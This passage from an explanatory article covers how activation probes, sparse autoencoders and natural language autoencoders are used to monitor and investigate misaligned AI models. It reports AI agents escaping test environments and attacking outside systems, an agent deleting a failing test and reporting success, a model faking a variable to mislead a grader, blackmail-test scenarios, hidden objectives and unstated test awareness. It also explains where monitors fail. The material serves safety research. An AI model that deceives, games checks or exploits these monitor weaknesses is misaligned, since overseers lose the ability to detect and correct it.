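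OpenAI also uses activation probes as a first layer of monitoring, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The article doesn't mention SAE features. When the probes detect a suspicious pattern, reviewer models examine the model's reasoning and tool use. Investigating agents can then read the full transcript and decide whether a person needs to intervene.

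OpenAI tested this system on records of an incident in which its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had expanded the system after the incident and so knew what it should catch. In a new case in September 2026, a model in training exploited a faulty network setting to reach the internet. The system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing it three minutes later.

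An alert after 15 minutes would come too late to stop a chat reply that takes 20 seconds to write. It can be early enough for an agent that works for days, if the agent can't do serious damage in the meantime.

### Very long inputs

Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini are designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using raw activations from one layer in the middle of the model. They score only the user's prompt, so they finish before the reply starts, but their results on long text are also relevant to monitors that score replies.

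Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts. To test them on long prompts, they hid short harmful requests in large amounts of computer code and made harmless long prompts in a similar way. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Method | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
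| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe, highest 10-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash asked to classify the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Harmless tokens dilute an attack when the monitor takes a plain average over tokens, and enough of them can outweigh it even when the monitor uses attention to weight the tokens. Suppose each of 20 attack tokens has e⁶ ≈ 403 times the weight of an ordinary token. Together they get 89% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt, but less than 1% in a 900,000-token prompt.

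The moving average had the opposite problem. With α = 0.5, the latest token supplies half of each score, so the smoothing does little to stop isolated spikes from raising alerts. Anthropic's probe also uses a moving average, but it was trained using scores smoothed over 16 tokens, which should make it less sensitive to spikes. But tests of its design only went up to 20,000 tokens, so they don't show how well it would work on prompts of this size.

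The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests combines attention with short windows. For the window ending at token t, it computes

v̄_t = Σ α_j v_j / Σ α_j

where both sums run over the latest ten tokens, v_j is the value of token j, and α_j is its attention weight. The probe has ten sets of weights and takes the highest window score. An attack token now competes for weight with nine neighbours instead of the whole prompt. A monitor could use the same rule during decode, because it needs only the latest ten tokens and the highest score so far.

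Training an attention probe on long prompts gave similar accuracy but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, because the activations didn't fit in the processors' memory. Changing the pooling rule is therefore the better first step for most builders.

A probe that does well on long prompts can still miss many attacks. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks that unfolded over several turns and 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% and 21%, which is one reason to use a language model as a second stage.

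### When bad sessions are rare

Even a good first stage produces mostly false alarms if the behaviour is rare. Suppose a service handles a million sessions, of which 100 are bad. Its monitor catches 93% of the bad sessions and flags 5.5% of the harmless ones, matching the share of all traffic that Anthropic's probe sent to its second stage.

- The monitor flags 93 of the 100 bad sessions.
- It also flags 5.5% of the 999,900 harmless ones, about 55,000.
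- The share of alerts that are correct is 93 / (93 + 54,995), or 0.17%.

About one alert in 590 is correct. Checking every alert, at five minutes each, would take a person about 4,600 hours. Stopping every flagged session would interrupt one harmless session in 18.

The same detector would work well alone for a common behaviour. If half of all runs involved reward hacking, which is the low end of the range Goodfire found, 94% of the alerts would be correct. At a base rate of 5.6%, half would be correct, and at lower rates most would be false alarms. A builder therefore needs at least a rough estimate of how common the behaviour is before deciding whether an alert can trigger an action by itself.

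For rare behaviour, a second stage has to remove nearly all the false alarms while keeping nearly all the correct ones. At the 90% rate assumed in the table, it keeps about 84 of the 93 bad sessions.

| Share of harmless escalated sessions still flagged | False alerts left | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,499 | 1.5% |
| 1% | 550 | 13% |
| 0.15% | 82 | 50% |

A rate of 1% may be good enough if a person reviews the final alerts. It leaves 634 alerts, which would take about 53 hours to review at five minutes each. If an alert automatically ends the session, even a rate of 0.15% means that half of the people cut off did nothing wrong.

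These false-positive rates apply to sessions the first stage has already flagged, which are much harder to judge than ordinary ones. They include nurses' questions about overdoses and security staff's questions about malware. A second stage that flags 0.15% of ordinary traffic may flag a far larger share of these sessions, so the builder has to measure its false-positive rate on them.

The second stage is more useful if it uses different evidence from the first. If both respond to the same alarming words, they will make the same mistakes, and the second will clear few of the first's false alarms. A language model that reads the text, or an agent that checks which tools the monitored model used and what happened next, can use information that a probe on one layer may miss.

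The second stage can't catch bad sessions that the first stage doesn't send it, so overall recall here is 0.93 × 0.90, or about 84%. Lowering the first threshold would catch more bad sessions but also send more harmless ones to the second stage, which takes more computation and requires the second stage to be even more accurate. Kramár and colleagues limit second checks by using two thresholds. Their system accepts prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends only the rest to Gemini. With about 8% of prompts going to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weighted error was lower than for the probe or Flash alone, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped. In the example with 100 bad sessions in a million, flagging sessions without a second check would be safe only if very few harmless ones scored above the upper threshold.

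The second check also has to finish before the harm occurs. A chat system can pause the reply while the check runs, which delays only the sessions the probe flagged. An agent can wait before its next action, such as sending an email or running a command. If the reply or the agent continues during the check, the check can only limit the damage.

The builder can't learn much about what the first stage misses by checking a random sample of unflagged sessions. In the example, only seven bad sessions remain among about 945,000 unflagged ones, so a sample of 10,000 would probably contain none. The builder has to estimate recall by running known bad sessions, including new attacks that weren't in either stage's training data, through the whole system.

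## Using feature readings to investigate misaligned behaviour

A monitor checks for behaviour that someone has already defined, whereas an investigation usually starts with a conversation in which a model did something its developer didn't expect, such as misreporting a tool's output. Investigators then try to find out why the model did it. The best-known uses of feature readings in alignment research are such investigations.

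### From one transcript to a tested feature

Anthropic says its researchers usually find a transcript with worrying behaviour, identify important features active in it, and use those features to check other transcripts or build an attribution graph. A careful investigation also needs a comparison and an intervention, for example when a coding agent has deleted a failing test and told the user that all tests passed.

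1. Mark the tokens where the behaviour begins, here the ones just before the delete command.
2. List the features active on those tokens.
3. Read the same features in a matched harmless transcript, and keep those that differ. The best match is another run of the same prompt in which the agent repaired the code.
4. Form a hypothesis that could turn out to be wrong. If a "concealment" feature contributed to the deletion, lowering it should make deletions rarer.
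5. Lower the feature, generate the rest of the conversation many times, and count the deletions.
6. Search other transcripts for the feature, and read the matches.

The comparison is necessary because many of the features from step 2 will concern syntax or particular words. For the system card of Claude Opus 4.6, the report released with the model, Anthropic used contrasting prompts to isolate groups of relevant features. The system card still describes studying transcripts through feature activations as unwieldy.

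Step 5 needs enough runs and a control. A fall from 30 deletions in 100 runs to 10 in 100 is very unlikely to be due to chance, but a fall from 3 in 10 runs to 1 in 10 could easily be. The control is an equally large change to the activations in a random direction, because any large change can disrupt what the model was doing.

### The blind auditing game

In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), one team trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and four other teams tried to discover it. The first team invented 52 biases of reward models, which are the models that score a chatbot's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, even for an omelette. The team taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models have these biases, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and hide the reason. The model also exploited biases left out of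 that training, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models.

Three teams, all with access to the training data, found the objective. The team without access failed. Several techniques helped, including asking the model to rate its own personality and starting its answer for it with a fake "hidden scratchpad".

The fastest team used an SAE and needed only one researcher and 90 minutes. It gave the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and checked which features activated. One of these features was most active on training documents about reward-model biases, and those documents explained the behaviour.

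Anthropic later found a simpler explanation for this result, which at first looked like a way to extract a secret from the model. The test sentence and the documents both discuss AI systems behaving in unintended ways. The researchers found the documents just as well without an SAE by searching the training data for text similar in meaning to the sentence.

The SAE had a clearer advantage in a second test. Searching the training data with the chocolate omelette recipe returned only other recipes. But some of the features active while the model wrote the recipe were for reward-model biases, and switching those features on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate.

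The game is weak evidence about how much SAEs help in a real audit. It had only four teams, and the winning SAE team also had the training data. A real model's problem may not trace back to a small set of documents that fully explains it.

### Persona features and early warning

Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. For example, GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after training on insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used SAEs to look for the cause, using the before-and-after comparison described earlier.

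The feature with the strongest effect, which the researchers called "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Raising its activation made a well-behaved model give misaligned answers, and lowering it made a misaligned model behave better. Its activation also distinguished the misaligned models from the others. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour reversed most of the misalignment.

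The study gave some evidence that the toxic persona feature can give early warning of misalignment. When the researchers mixed correct and incorrect training data in different proportions, the feature sometimes became more active with only 5% incorrect data, when the standard test still found no misaligned answers. However, the researchers had already identified the feature by studying badly misaligned models. A developer facing a new kind of misalignment wouldn't know which of two million features to watch, and the labels might not help, as OpenAI's later "provocative" feature showed.

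### When a model recognises a test

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than in real use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often wrote that it was probably in a test. For the model's system card, published in September 2025, Anthropic compared feature activations on alignment tests at different stages of training. Many of the features whose activation increased most over training were related to fake or suspicious content, or to tests of AI systems.

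Suppressing the model's representations of these concepts increased misaligned behaviour in some tests, so some of its good results depended on recognising the tests. Anthropic still considered it better behaved than its predecessors. Suppressing SAE features worked no better than suppressing a direction computed from contrasting prompts. In this case, the SAE was most useful for identifying what to look for.

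Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports a study of models that often reason about how a test works or what it rewards. These models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in production, so the tests remained useful for comparing models.

For the Opus 4.6 audit, Anthropic subtracted the activations on an ordinary prompt from those on a matched prompt saying that the model was being tested. It then steered against the resulting direction at every layer while running nine alignment tests. In six of them, Opus 4.6 showed almost no sign of evaluation awareness even without steering. In the other three, stronger steering steadily reduced how often it mentioned a test. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so Anthropic also needed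 a way to measure awareness that didn't appear in the text.

### Describing an activation in sentences

An SAE gives an investigator a list of features to interpret. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead writes a few paragraphs about an activation. As Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain, an NLA has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation vector h and writes an explanation z. The reconstructor receives only z and tries to produce the original vector. Training minimises the average of

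‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. The idea is that an explanation from which the reconstructor can recover h must contain much of the information in h.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the explanation as its input and h as its target. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, because the choice of words is not differentiable. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes those with the lowest reconstruction errors more likely. For example, if three explanations have errors of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the third becomes more likely and the first less likely.

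This objective doesn't require the explanations to make sense to a person. Without preparation, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, because it had never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers first trained both parts on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each activation. During reinforcement learning, they also penalized the verbalizer for changing its writing too much.

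Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing h̄ gives an error of 0.50 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.7. Training on summaries gave an FVE of 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6–0.8.

### How far to trust the sentences

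NLA explanations often contain false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check claims about the input text. Broad claims about the subject were right more often than names or quotations, and claims that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. These checks cover only claims about the text, so they can't show whether a claim that a model "suspects a test" is true.

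A low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that an explanation is true, because the verbalizer and reconstructor could develop a code in which words don't have their ordinary meanings. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing explanations, translating them into French and reordering their points. The FVE fell only slightly, so the NLA wasn't encoding much information in exact wording or word order.

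*How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives a stronger reason for caution. Its experiments varied the Claude-written statements used to prepare an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Adding irrelevant statements had a limited effect. But an NLA prepared with entirely implausible statements reached nearly the same reconstruction accuracy as a normal one, even though 99.3% of the statements it produced were implausible. Paraphrasing would probably not expose this fault, because a paraphrase of a false statement usually keeps its meaning. An investigator therefore needs evidence from outside the NLA.

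### Checking explanations by other means

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sought such evidence for each of their main cases. In one, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. The NLA explanations of one transcript described the user as a native Russian speaker, even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when they replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

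The researchers then examined five transcripts, in each of which the model switched to a different language. The explanations mentioned the right language long before the model used it and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired an English translation of a prompt with a reply in the original language. They later found such examples.

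In another case, the model had to use a tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph supported this, because features for "ends with 91" were already active on the question. The explanations mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

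An investigator can also test an explanation by editing it. In a third case, a system prompt showed that even numbers would earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation at one token:

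h_new = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

Here Δ is the difference between the reconstructions, and α sets the strength of the change. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change. This is good evidence because the edit included nothing about choosing odd numbers.

A similar test on a poem was less conclusive. The researchers replaced the planned rhyme "rabbit" with "mouse" in an explanation, and the model changed its rhyme about half the time. Some completions were odd, and the edit may simply have made the word "mouse" more likely.

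In a more worrying example, from the audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, the model was told not to use macros but used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used=True" to its script. The false variable is itself evidence of deception, but only the NLA explanations described it as a way to mislead a grader. The model's written output contained no such reasoning.

### Evaluation awareness that Opus 4.6 did not state

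One test measures whether Opus 4.6 will blackmail an engineer at a fictional company after it learns that he plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one run, the model didn't blackmail him, and its reasoning didn't mention a test, but an NLA explanation included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each transcript, generated an explanation for each token, and had a language model judge whether the explanation expressed evaluation awareness. They counted a transcript as showing evaluation awareness if at least one explanation did. On 186 explanations, the judge agreed with two of the researchers 97% of the time.

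Because nobody can directly observe whether the model recognised a test, the researchers changed conditions that should make recognition more or less likely and checked whether the NLA measure changed in the expected direction.

| Change | Effect on NLA-measured awareness |
|---|---|
| Tests compared with real use | Above 5% on 10 of 16 tests; 4% on internal coding conversations |
| Steering towards or away from evaluation awareness | Rose or fell as expected on all six tests |
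| Rewriting test prompts to be more realistic | Stayed the same or fell on all 11 tests, though several differences were within noise |

On seven of the ten tests above 5%, the model never mentioned being in a test. The researchers computed the steering direction separately from the NLA, and the realism result involved no change to the model's activations. Together, the steering and realism results make it unlikely that the NLA was only responding to one quirk of the test prompts.

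The exact percentages are much less reliable than the direction of the changes. Counting a transcript as aware after one positive explanation is a form of maximum pooling, so false alarms accumulate across explanations. Even if only 0.1% of explanations were false positives, independently of one another, 4.9% of transcripts with no awareness would count as aware. The 4% rate on internal coding conversations is also a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate, because it comes from two transcripts out of 50, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 14%. Both transcripts contained discussions about designing tests.

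The method also missed test awareness that the model had stated openly. On the blackmail test, the NLA measure was lower than the rate at which the model mentioned a test in writing. Sampling may be part of the cause, because the measure used only 50 tokens from a reply several thousand tokens long. If awareness appeared in the explanations of 1% of tokens, 50 samples would catch it only 39% of the time. But sampling can't fully explain the gap, because even the explanations for tokens next to the model's statement didn't mention a test.

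Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend the measure for comparing tests or conditions, not for estimating how strongly a model believes it is in a test. Linear probes might allow the same comparison. Anthropic plans to use NLAs in future pre-release audits to check whether a model is aware of being tested but doesn't say so.

### Repeating the audit without the training data

Anthropic also used the hidden-objective model to compare NLAs with SAEs. An earlier study had shown that auditing agents, language models that investigate another model with a set of tools, could find the objective with an SAE trained on the planted documents but not with one trained without them. Their success with the first SAE therefore looked more like a search of its training data.

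Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a new SAE and an NLA only on generic text. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 different combinations of these tools and asked it to find the cause of the model's behaviour. With the NLA and the ability to talk to the model, Sonnet could identify reward-model bias without access to the training data. The SAE did not reliably help. It had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for the objective behind them.

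The NLA's two parts started as copies of the model under investigation, so their weights already contained what that model had learned about reward-model biases. This important advantage was fair, because a developer can do the same with its own model, but it means the result depended on more than a better way of describing activations.

The result also depended on the layer. The output of an NLA applied to a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned reward-model biases, while the output from a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned the habits but not the objective. An auditor who used only the later layer could have missed the cause. When Sonnet could search only the pretraining data, where the documents had been planted, it often found them almost immediately, so the NLA added nothing.

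The scoring may favour the NLA somewhat, because the researchers changed the grading rule after finding that an earlier version gave too little credit to evidence from inside the model. They checked the new rule against their own judgement of 22 reports before applying it to every run. The audit also used one deliberately altered model with one known answer. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of bad habits Sonnet found.

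### Real incidents

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

Anthropic found three of the four incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access such as public IP addresses. Claude reviewed these and found no further incidents of similar or greater severity. The transcript text was enough for this search because an attack on an outside system leaves addresses and commands there.

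The model's text is less informative about why it acted. In the fourth incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke its intended target, tried eight times to leave the exercise, and then attacked another organisation's machine. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the model considered in only 1% of its reasoning blocks that the machine might belong to an outsider. When Anthropic questioned it afterwards, the model said in 79% of its answers that the machine had been built for the exercise, and in the other 21% that the machine was real but still part of the exercise.

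Such answers are weak evidence of what happened during the attack. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a model questioned afterwards can draw new conclusions from the full transcript or answer dishonestly. Reading an activation from the time of the attack reduces the first problem, because the NLA receives only that activation. It may also reduce the second, but nobody has shown that an NLA stays accurate when a model is trying to deceive.

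### When written reasoning becomes less informative

Investigators can often start by reading the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. This works less well if the model solves more of the problem without writing its reasoning down. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey gives this as a reason for Anthropic's interpretability team to shift its focus from the long-term goal of fully understanding how neural networks work to safety work that could be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind had announced a similar change a year earlier.

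Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's report that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The team now works on detecting misalignment that models don't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey says that investigations of incidents such as the cyberattacks often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in its context influenced its decision.

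These are good reasons to develop activation readings, but they don't make the readings more accurate. As written reasoning becomes less informative, investigators lose one of the easiest ways to check an activation reading, so independent evidence from interventions, matched prompts and training data becomes more important.

### Leads and alerts

A reading can be useful in an investigation even if it is often wrong. Suppose an investigator lists 50 features from a transcript and only one contributed to the behaviour. Checking the other 49 takes time, but the investigator can use interventions to rule them out before anyone acts on them. The NLA's explanation of the Russian replies was useful in this way, because the researchers learned from it what kind of training data to look for.

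A live monitor has to act on a feature reading before anyone can test it. It also examines mostly harmless conversations, whereas an investigator starts with one where something has already gone wrong. A feature that explains one incident may still activate on thousands of harmless messages.

NLAs also take a lot of compute to run. One explanation can be nearly 500 tokens long, so explaining every token of a 500-token reply could mean generating almost 250,000 more tokens with a verbalizer as large as the original model. Explaining only a few tokens takes less compute but can miss a brief signal, which may have happened on the blackmail test.

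As with SAEs, it is more practical to use an NLA to discover a behaviour and a direct probe for live alerts. Audits before release can use slower methods, because researchers have time to test each lead. A developer could also track the toxic persona feature across training checkpoints and investigate any rise before users have access to the model.

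## How a feature reading can miss or misstate a behaviour

A live monitor acts on a reading before anyone can test it, so its builder has to look for errors in advance. These errors can come from the SAE, from the examples used to choose the feature, or from a later change in the model or its traffic. The table lists some symptoms, a possible cause of each, and a test to run first.

| Symptom | Possible cause | First test |
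|---|---|---|
| A direct probe finds the behaviour, but a few features don't | The SAE lost the information or spread it over many features | Train probes on h, on ĥ and on all the features |
| A feature misses one recognisable kind of case | A more specific feature has replaced it there | List the features active on the missed cases |
| A retrained SAE has no matching feature | The dictionary depends on the training run | Score the same messages with both SAEs |
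| Fiction, translations or refusals raise alerts | The feature tracks a topic, not conduct | Add harmless texts on the same topic |
| The alert rate changes after an update | The model's activations have shifted | Run the same labelled messages through both versions |
| Alerts become rarer as training penalises them | The monitor has stopped tracking the behaviour | Check with a detector that played no part in training |

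### What the SAE leaves out

A monitor that reads only SAE features can't use anything in the reconstruction error, h − ĥ. If a harmful and a harmless message differ only in that error, the monitor gives them the same score.

The reconstruction error matters more because much of it is structured rather than random noise. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a linear function of the activation h could predict about half of the error vector and over 90% of its length. They also found that larger SAEs mostly reconstructed poorly in the same contexts as smaller ones, so a builder can't assume that a bigger dictionary will cover those contexts.

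The builder can check whether the error matters for a particular behaviour by repeating Google DeepMind's comparison of probes on h and ĥ, which found a loss mainly on new jailbreaks. The SAE doesn't always lose the signal, though. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports that SAE features detected deception in Gemma 2 27B about as well as raw activations, or slightly worse, on most datasets. With some probes, the features did better when an honest answer could have helped someone do harm.

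Extra training can reduce the error. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, changed the objective for the last 25 million training tokens so that the SAE also learned to preserve the language model's predictions. Replacing h with ĥ makes those predictions worse, and the new objective cut this damage by 20–50%. Tests of the features' usefulness gave mixed results. A builder can also record the size of the error on each message and send unusually high values to another detector. A large error means that the features describe less of the activation than usual, but it isn't a sign of misconduct.

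A low average error doesn't guarantee that the dictionary contains a rare concept. Suppose a concept appears on one token in 100,000 and accounts for a fifth of the squared length of h there. Leaving it out raises the average error by only two parts in a million, so training does almost nothing to make the SAE learn it. If a probe can detect the concept from all the features but not from the best five, the information is spread across many features. If only a probe on h can detect it, the SAE has lost the information. The builder can then train the SAE further on text that contains the concept, or use the probe on h instead.

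### A specific feature that replaces a general one

Larger dictionaries often split one concept into several features. For example, in *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one feature for tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another for those that start with an upper-case "L". Splitting does little harm if the builder finds all the resulting features. Absorption is harder to notice because the general feature still exists and its top examples look right.

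In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a feature for tokens that start with "S" had an F1 of 0.81, but it stayed off on "short". A feature for the word "short" fired instead. The "short" feature's direction matched a "starts with S" probe only about a fifth as well as the general feature's did, but the "short" feature was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S" information. When the researchers removed the part of its direction that matched the probe, ablating the feature no longer had a significant effect on the model's spelling.

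The sparsity penalty causes absorption. Suppose that "scam" and "romance scam" are represented by perpendicular unit vectors p and c, and that every romance scam contains both. Two separate features with activations of 1 would add 2λ to the training loss. A single feature with direction (p + c)/√2 and activation √2 reconstructs the same vector and adds only 1.41λ. The "scam" feature then has to stay off for romance scams. It can do this if its encoder row is p − c, which gives 1 for other scams and 1 − 1 = 0 for romance scams. The SAE still reconstructs both kinds of scam perfectly, but a monitor on the "scam" feature misses every romance scam.

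Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the loss in a simple case where one feature occurs only alongside a more general one. They also reproduced absorption with four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only alongside another, the SAE's general feature stopped activating where both were present.

They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries, but no choice of size or sparsity removed it. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the general feature is completely off and one other feature activates in its place. Spelling has an unusually clean hierarchy, so the rates may differ for a concept such as fraud.

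The same approach works for a monitor. The builder collects cases that a direct probe catches and the general feature misses, lists the features active on them, and ablates the strongest. The builder can then add the features that carry the missing information to the score, merging them with the general feature at each token. This fixes only the gaps that the test cases reveal. Changing the SAE is a more general remedy. *Tree SAE* (2026), for instance, proposes a dictionary that learns general and specific features as a hierarchy.

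### A different dictionary from each training run

SAEs trained on the same model and text can also learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random initialization. Just 30% of the features appeared in every run. TopK SAEs varied more than ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 sparsity penalty. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE's features are a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

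Two dictionaries can describe the same information along different axes. Suppose a concept gives the values 3 and 0 on two features. If another dictionary rotates those directions by 45 degrees, the values become about 2.1 and 2.1. A threshold of 2.5 on either feature then misses the concept, although the reconstruction is just as good. The sparsity penalty is lower for the first dictionary, because its values add up to 3 instead of 4.2, but the penalty doesn't always determine which dictionary an SAE learns.

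*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another run. Stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict text. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare word forms, but groups of them covered directions that did reappear.

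If two SAEs are available for the same layer, the builder can prefer features that occur in both. With only one SAE, it is enough to keep that exact SAE and repeat the tests if it is replaced. A feature that occurs in only one SAE may still be useful, because a stable monitor score matters more than a stable feature. The builder can measure the score's stability directly by building the monitor on each SAE and comparing which test messages the two versions catch.

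### Topic mistaken for conduct

A "deception" feature may fire when a user asks about con artists, when a model writes a villain's dialogue, or when it refuses to help with a lie. All three involve the topic of deception, but the model isn't deceiving anyone. Confusion between topic and behaviour often starts with the examples used to choose the feature. If the texts with deceptive conduct are also the only ones about deception, a feature for the topic separates them perfectly from the rest.

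A feature can also respond to a model's instructions rather than its behaviour. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) identifies a few SAE features that were almost entirely on under one type of instruction and off under the other. These features may represent the instruction to deceive rather than the act of deceiving, so a monitor built on them could miss a model that deceives without being told to.

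*Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in misalignment research, describes a direct test of published deception probes. The test's honest examples included sarcasm, a game that allowed only wrong answers, and characters such as a medieval peasant who couldn't know the facts. In others, the model recited or translated someone else's deceptive line. The probes often had high false-positive rates on these texts, which suggests they responded to wording and framing.

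False statements are usually less likely text than true ones, so a probe trained on both may learn to detect surprising words. Better training examples can remove some of these shortcuts. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) proposes training a probe on elementary facts, with instructions that sometimes call for a false answer. When they did, all three models assigned the false answer more than 99% of the combined probability of the true and false answers, so being false no longer made it unlikely.

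Steering can test whether a feature controls the behaviour its label names. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), Llama 3.3 70B played a game with hidden roles and falsely claimed to be a "Snail" when it was the "Slugmaster". Turning features with deception-related labels up or down did not stop it from lying. The labels may have been wrong, or the SAE may not have captured what produced the lies. These features might still help to detect deception, since *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that detecting deception and controlling it do not always go together.

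### Why the right label for deception is hard to find

All these tests need examples with correct labels. Whether a false statement is deception depends on what the speaker believes and intends, and researchers can't observe either directly in a model. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that the lack of reliably labelled examples is the main obstacle to progress. They focus on strategic deception, which they define as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome.

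A learned reflex can look like strategic deception. If training teaches a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice, the model may have learned only to respond to the name, with no aim of misleading her. Researchers can look for a strategy by changing the situation, for example by telling the model that Alice already knows the answer. A strategic deceiver should then behave differently. One such test isn't conclusive, because the new information may change the model's behaviour for other reasons.

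Role-play can also make it unclear whether a model is being dishonest or writing fiction. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark of honesty, the model plays a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, but it also described the agent's posture and expression between lines of dialogue, as in a story. The answer would count as dishonest under MASK, although Gemini may have been writing a story for a reader who knew it was one. When the researchers asked Gemini who was most likely to have written such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers, which it rarely did for prompts from real applications. The question may have made Gemini more suspicious.

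A prompt can also change what a model treats as true. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, getting Gemini to say otherwise was very hard. By contrast, asking a model to stop role-playing a MASK character almost always worked. Smith and colleagues therefore think the Qwen prompt may have changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case "I am Qwen" would be a sincere mistake. A researcher who labels it a lie assumes that a belief measured in one conversation holds in the next.

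An apparently clear case of deception may not be one. In an early version of one test, the user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses and said that a correct answer would help build a bioweapon. Gemma 3 27B often chose a wrong letter. This would have counted as deception, but the model then told the user that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the plan.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems, but each alternative leaves others:

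- Detecting any statement the model believes to be false avoids having to identify its motive, but not its beliefs. It is also unclear whether fiction should count.
- A model's written reasoning can provide clear positive examples. But if every positive example contains a written plan to deceive, the test can't show whether a detector finds deception without one.
- Training a model to lie provides many examples, but it may produce reflexes instead of strategies.
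- Agents offer stronger evidence because their actions can contradict their words. Many other explanations remain possible, including simple errors.

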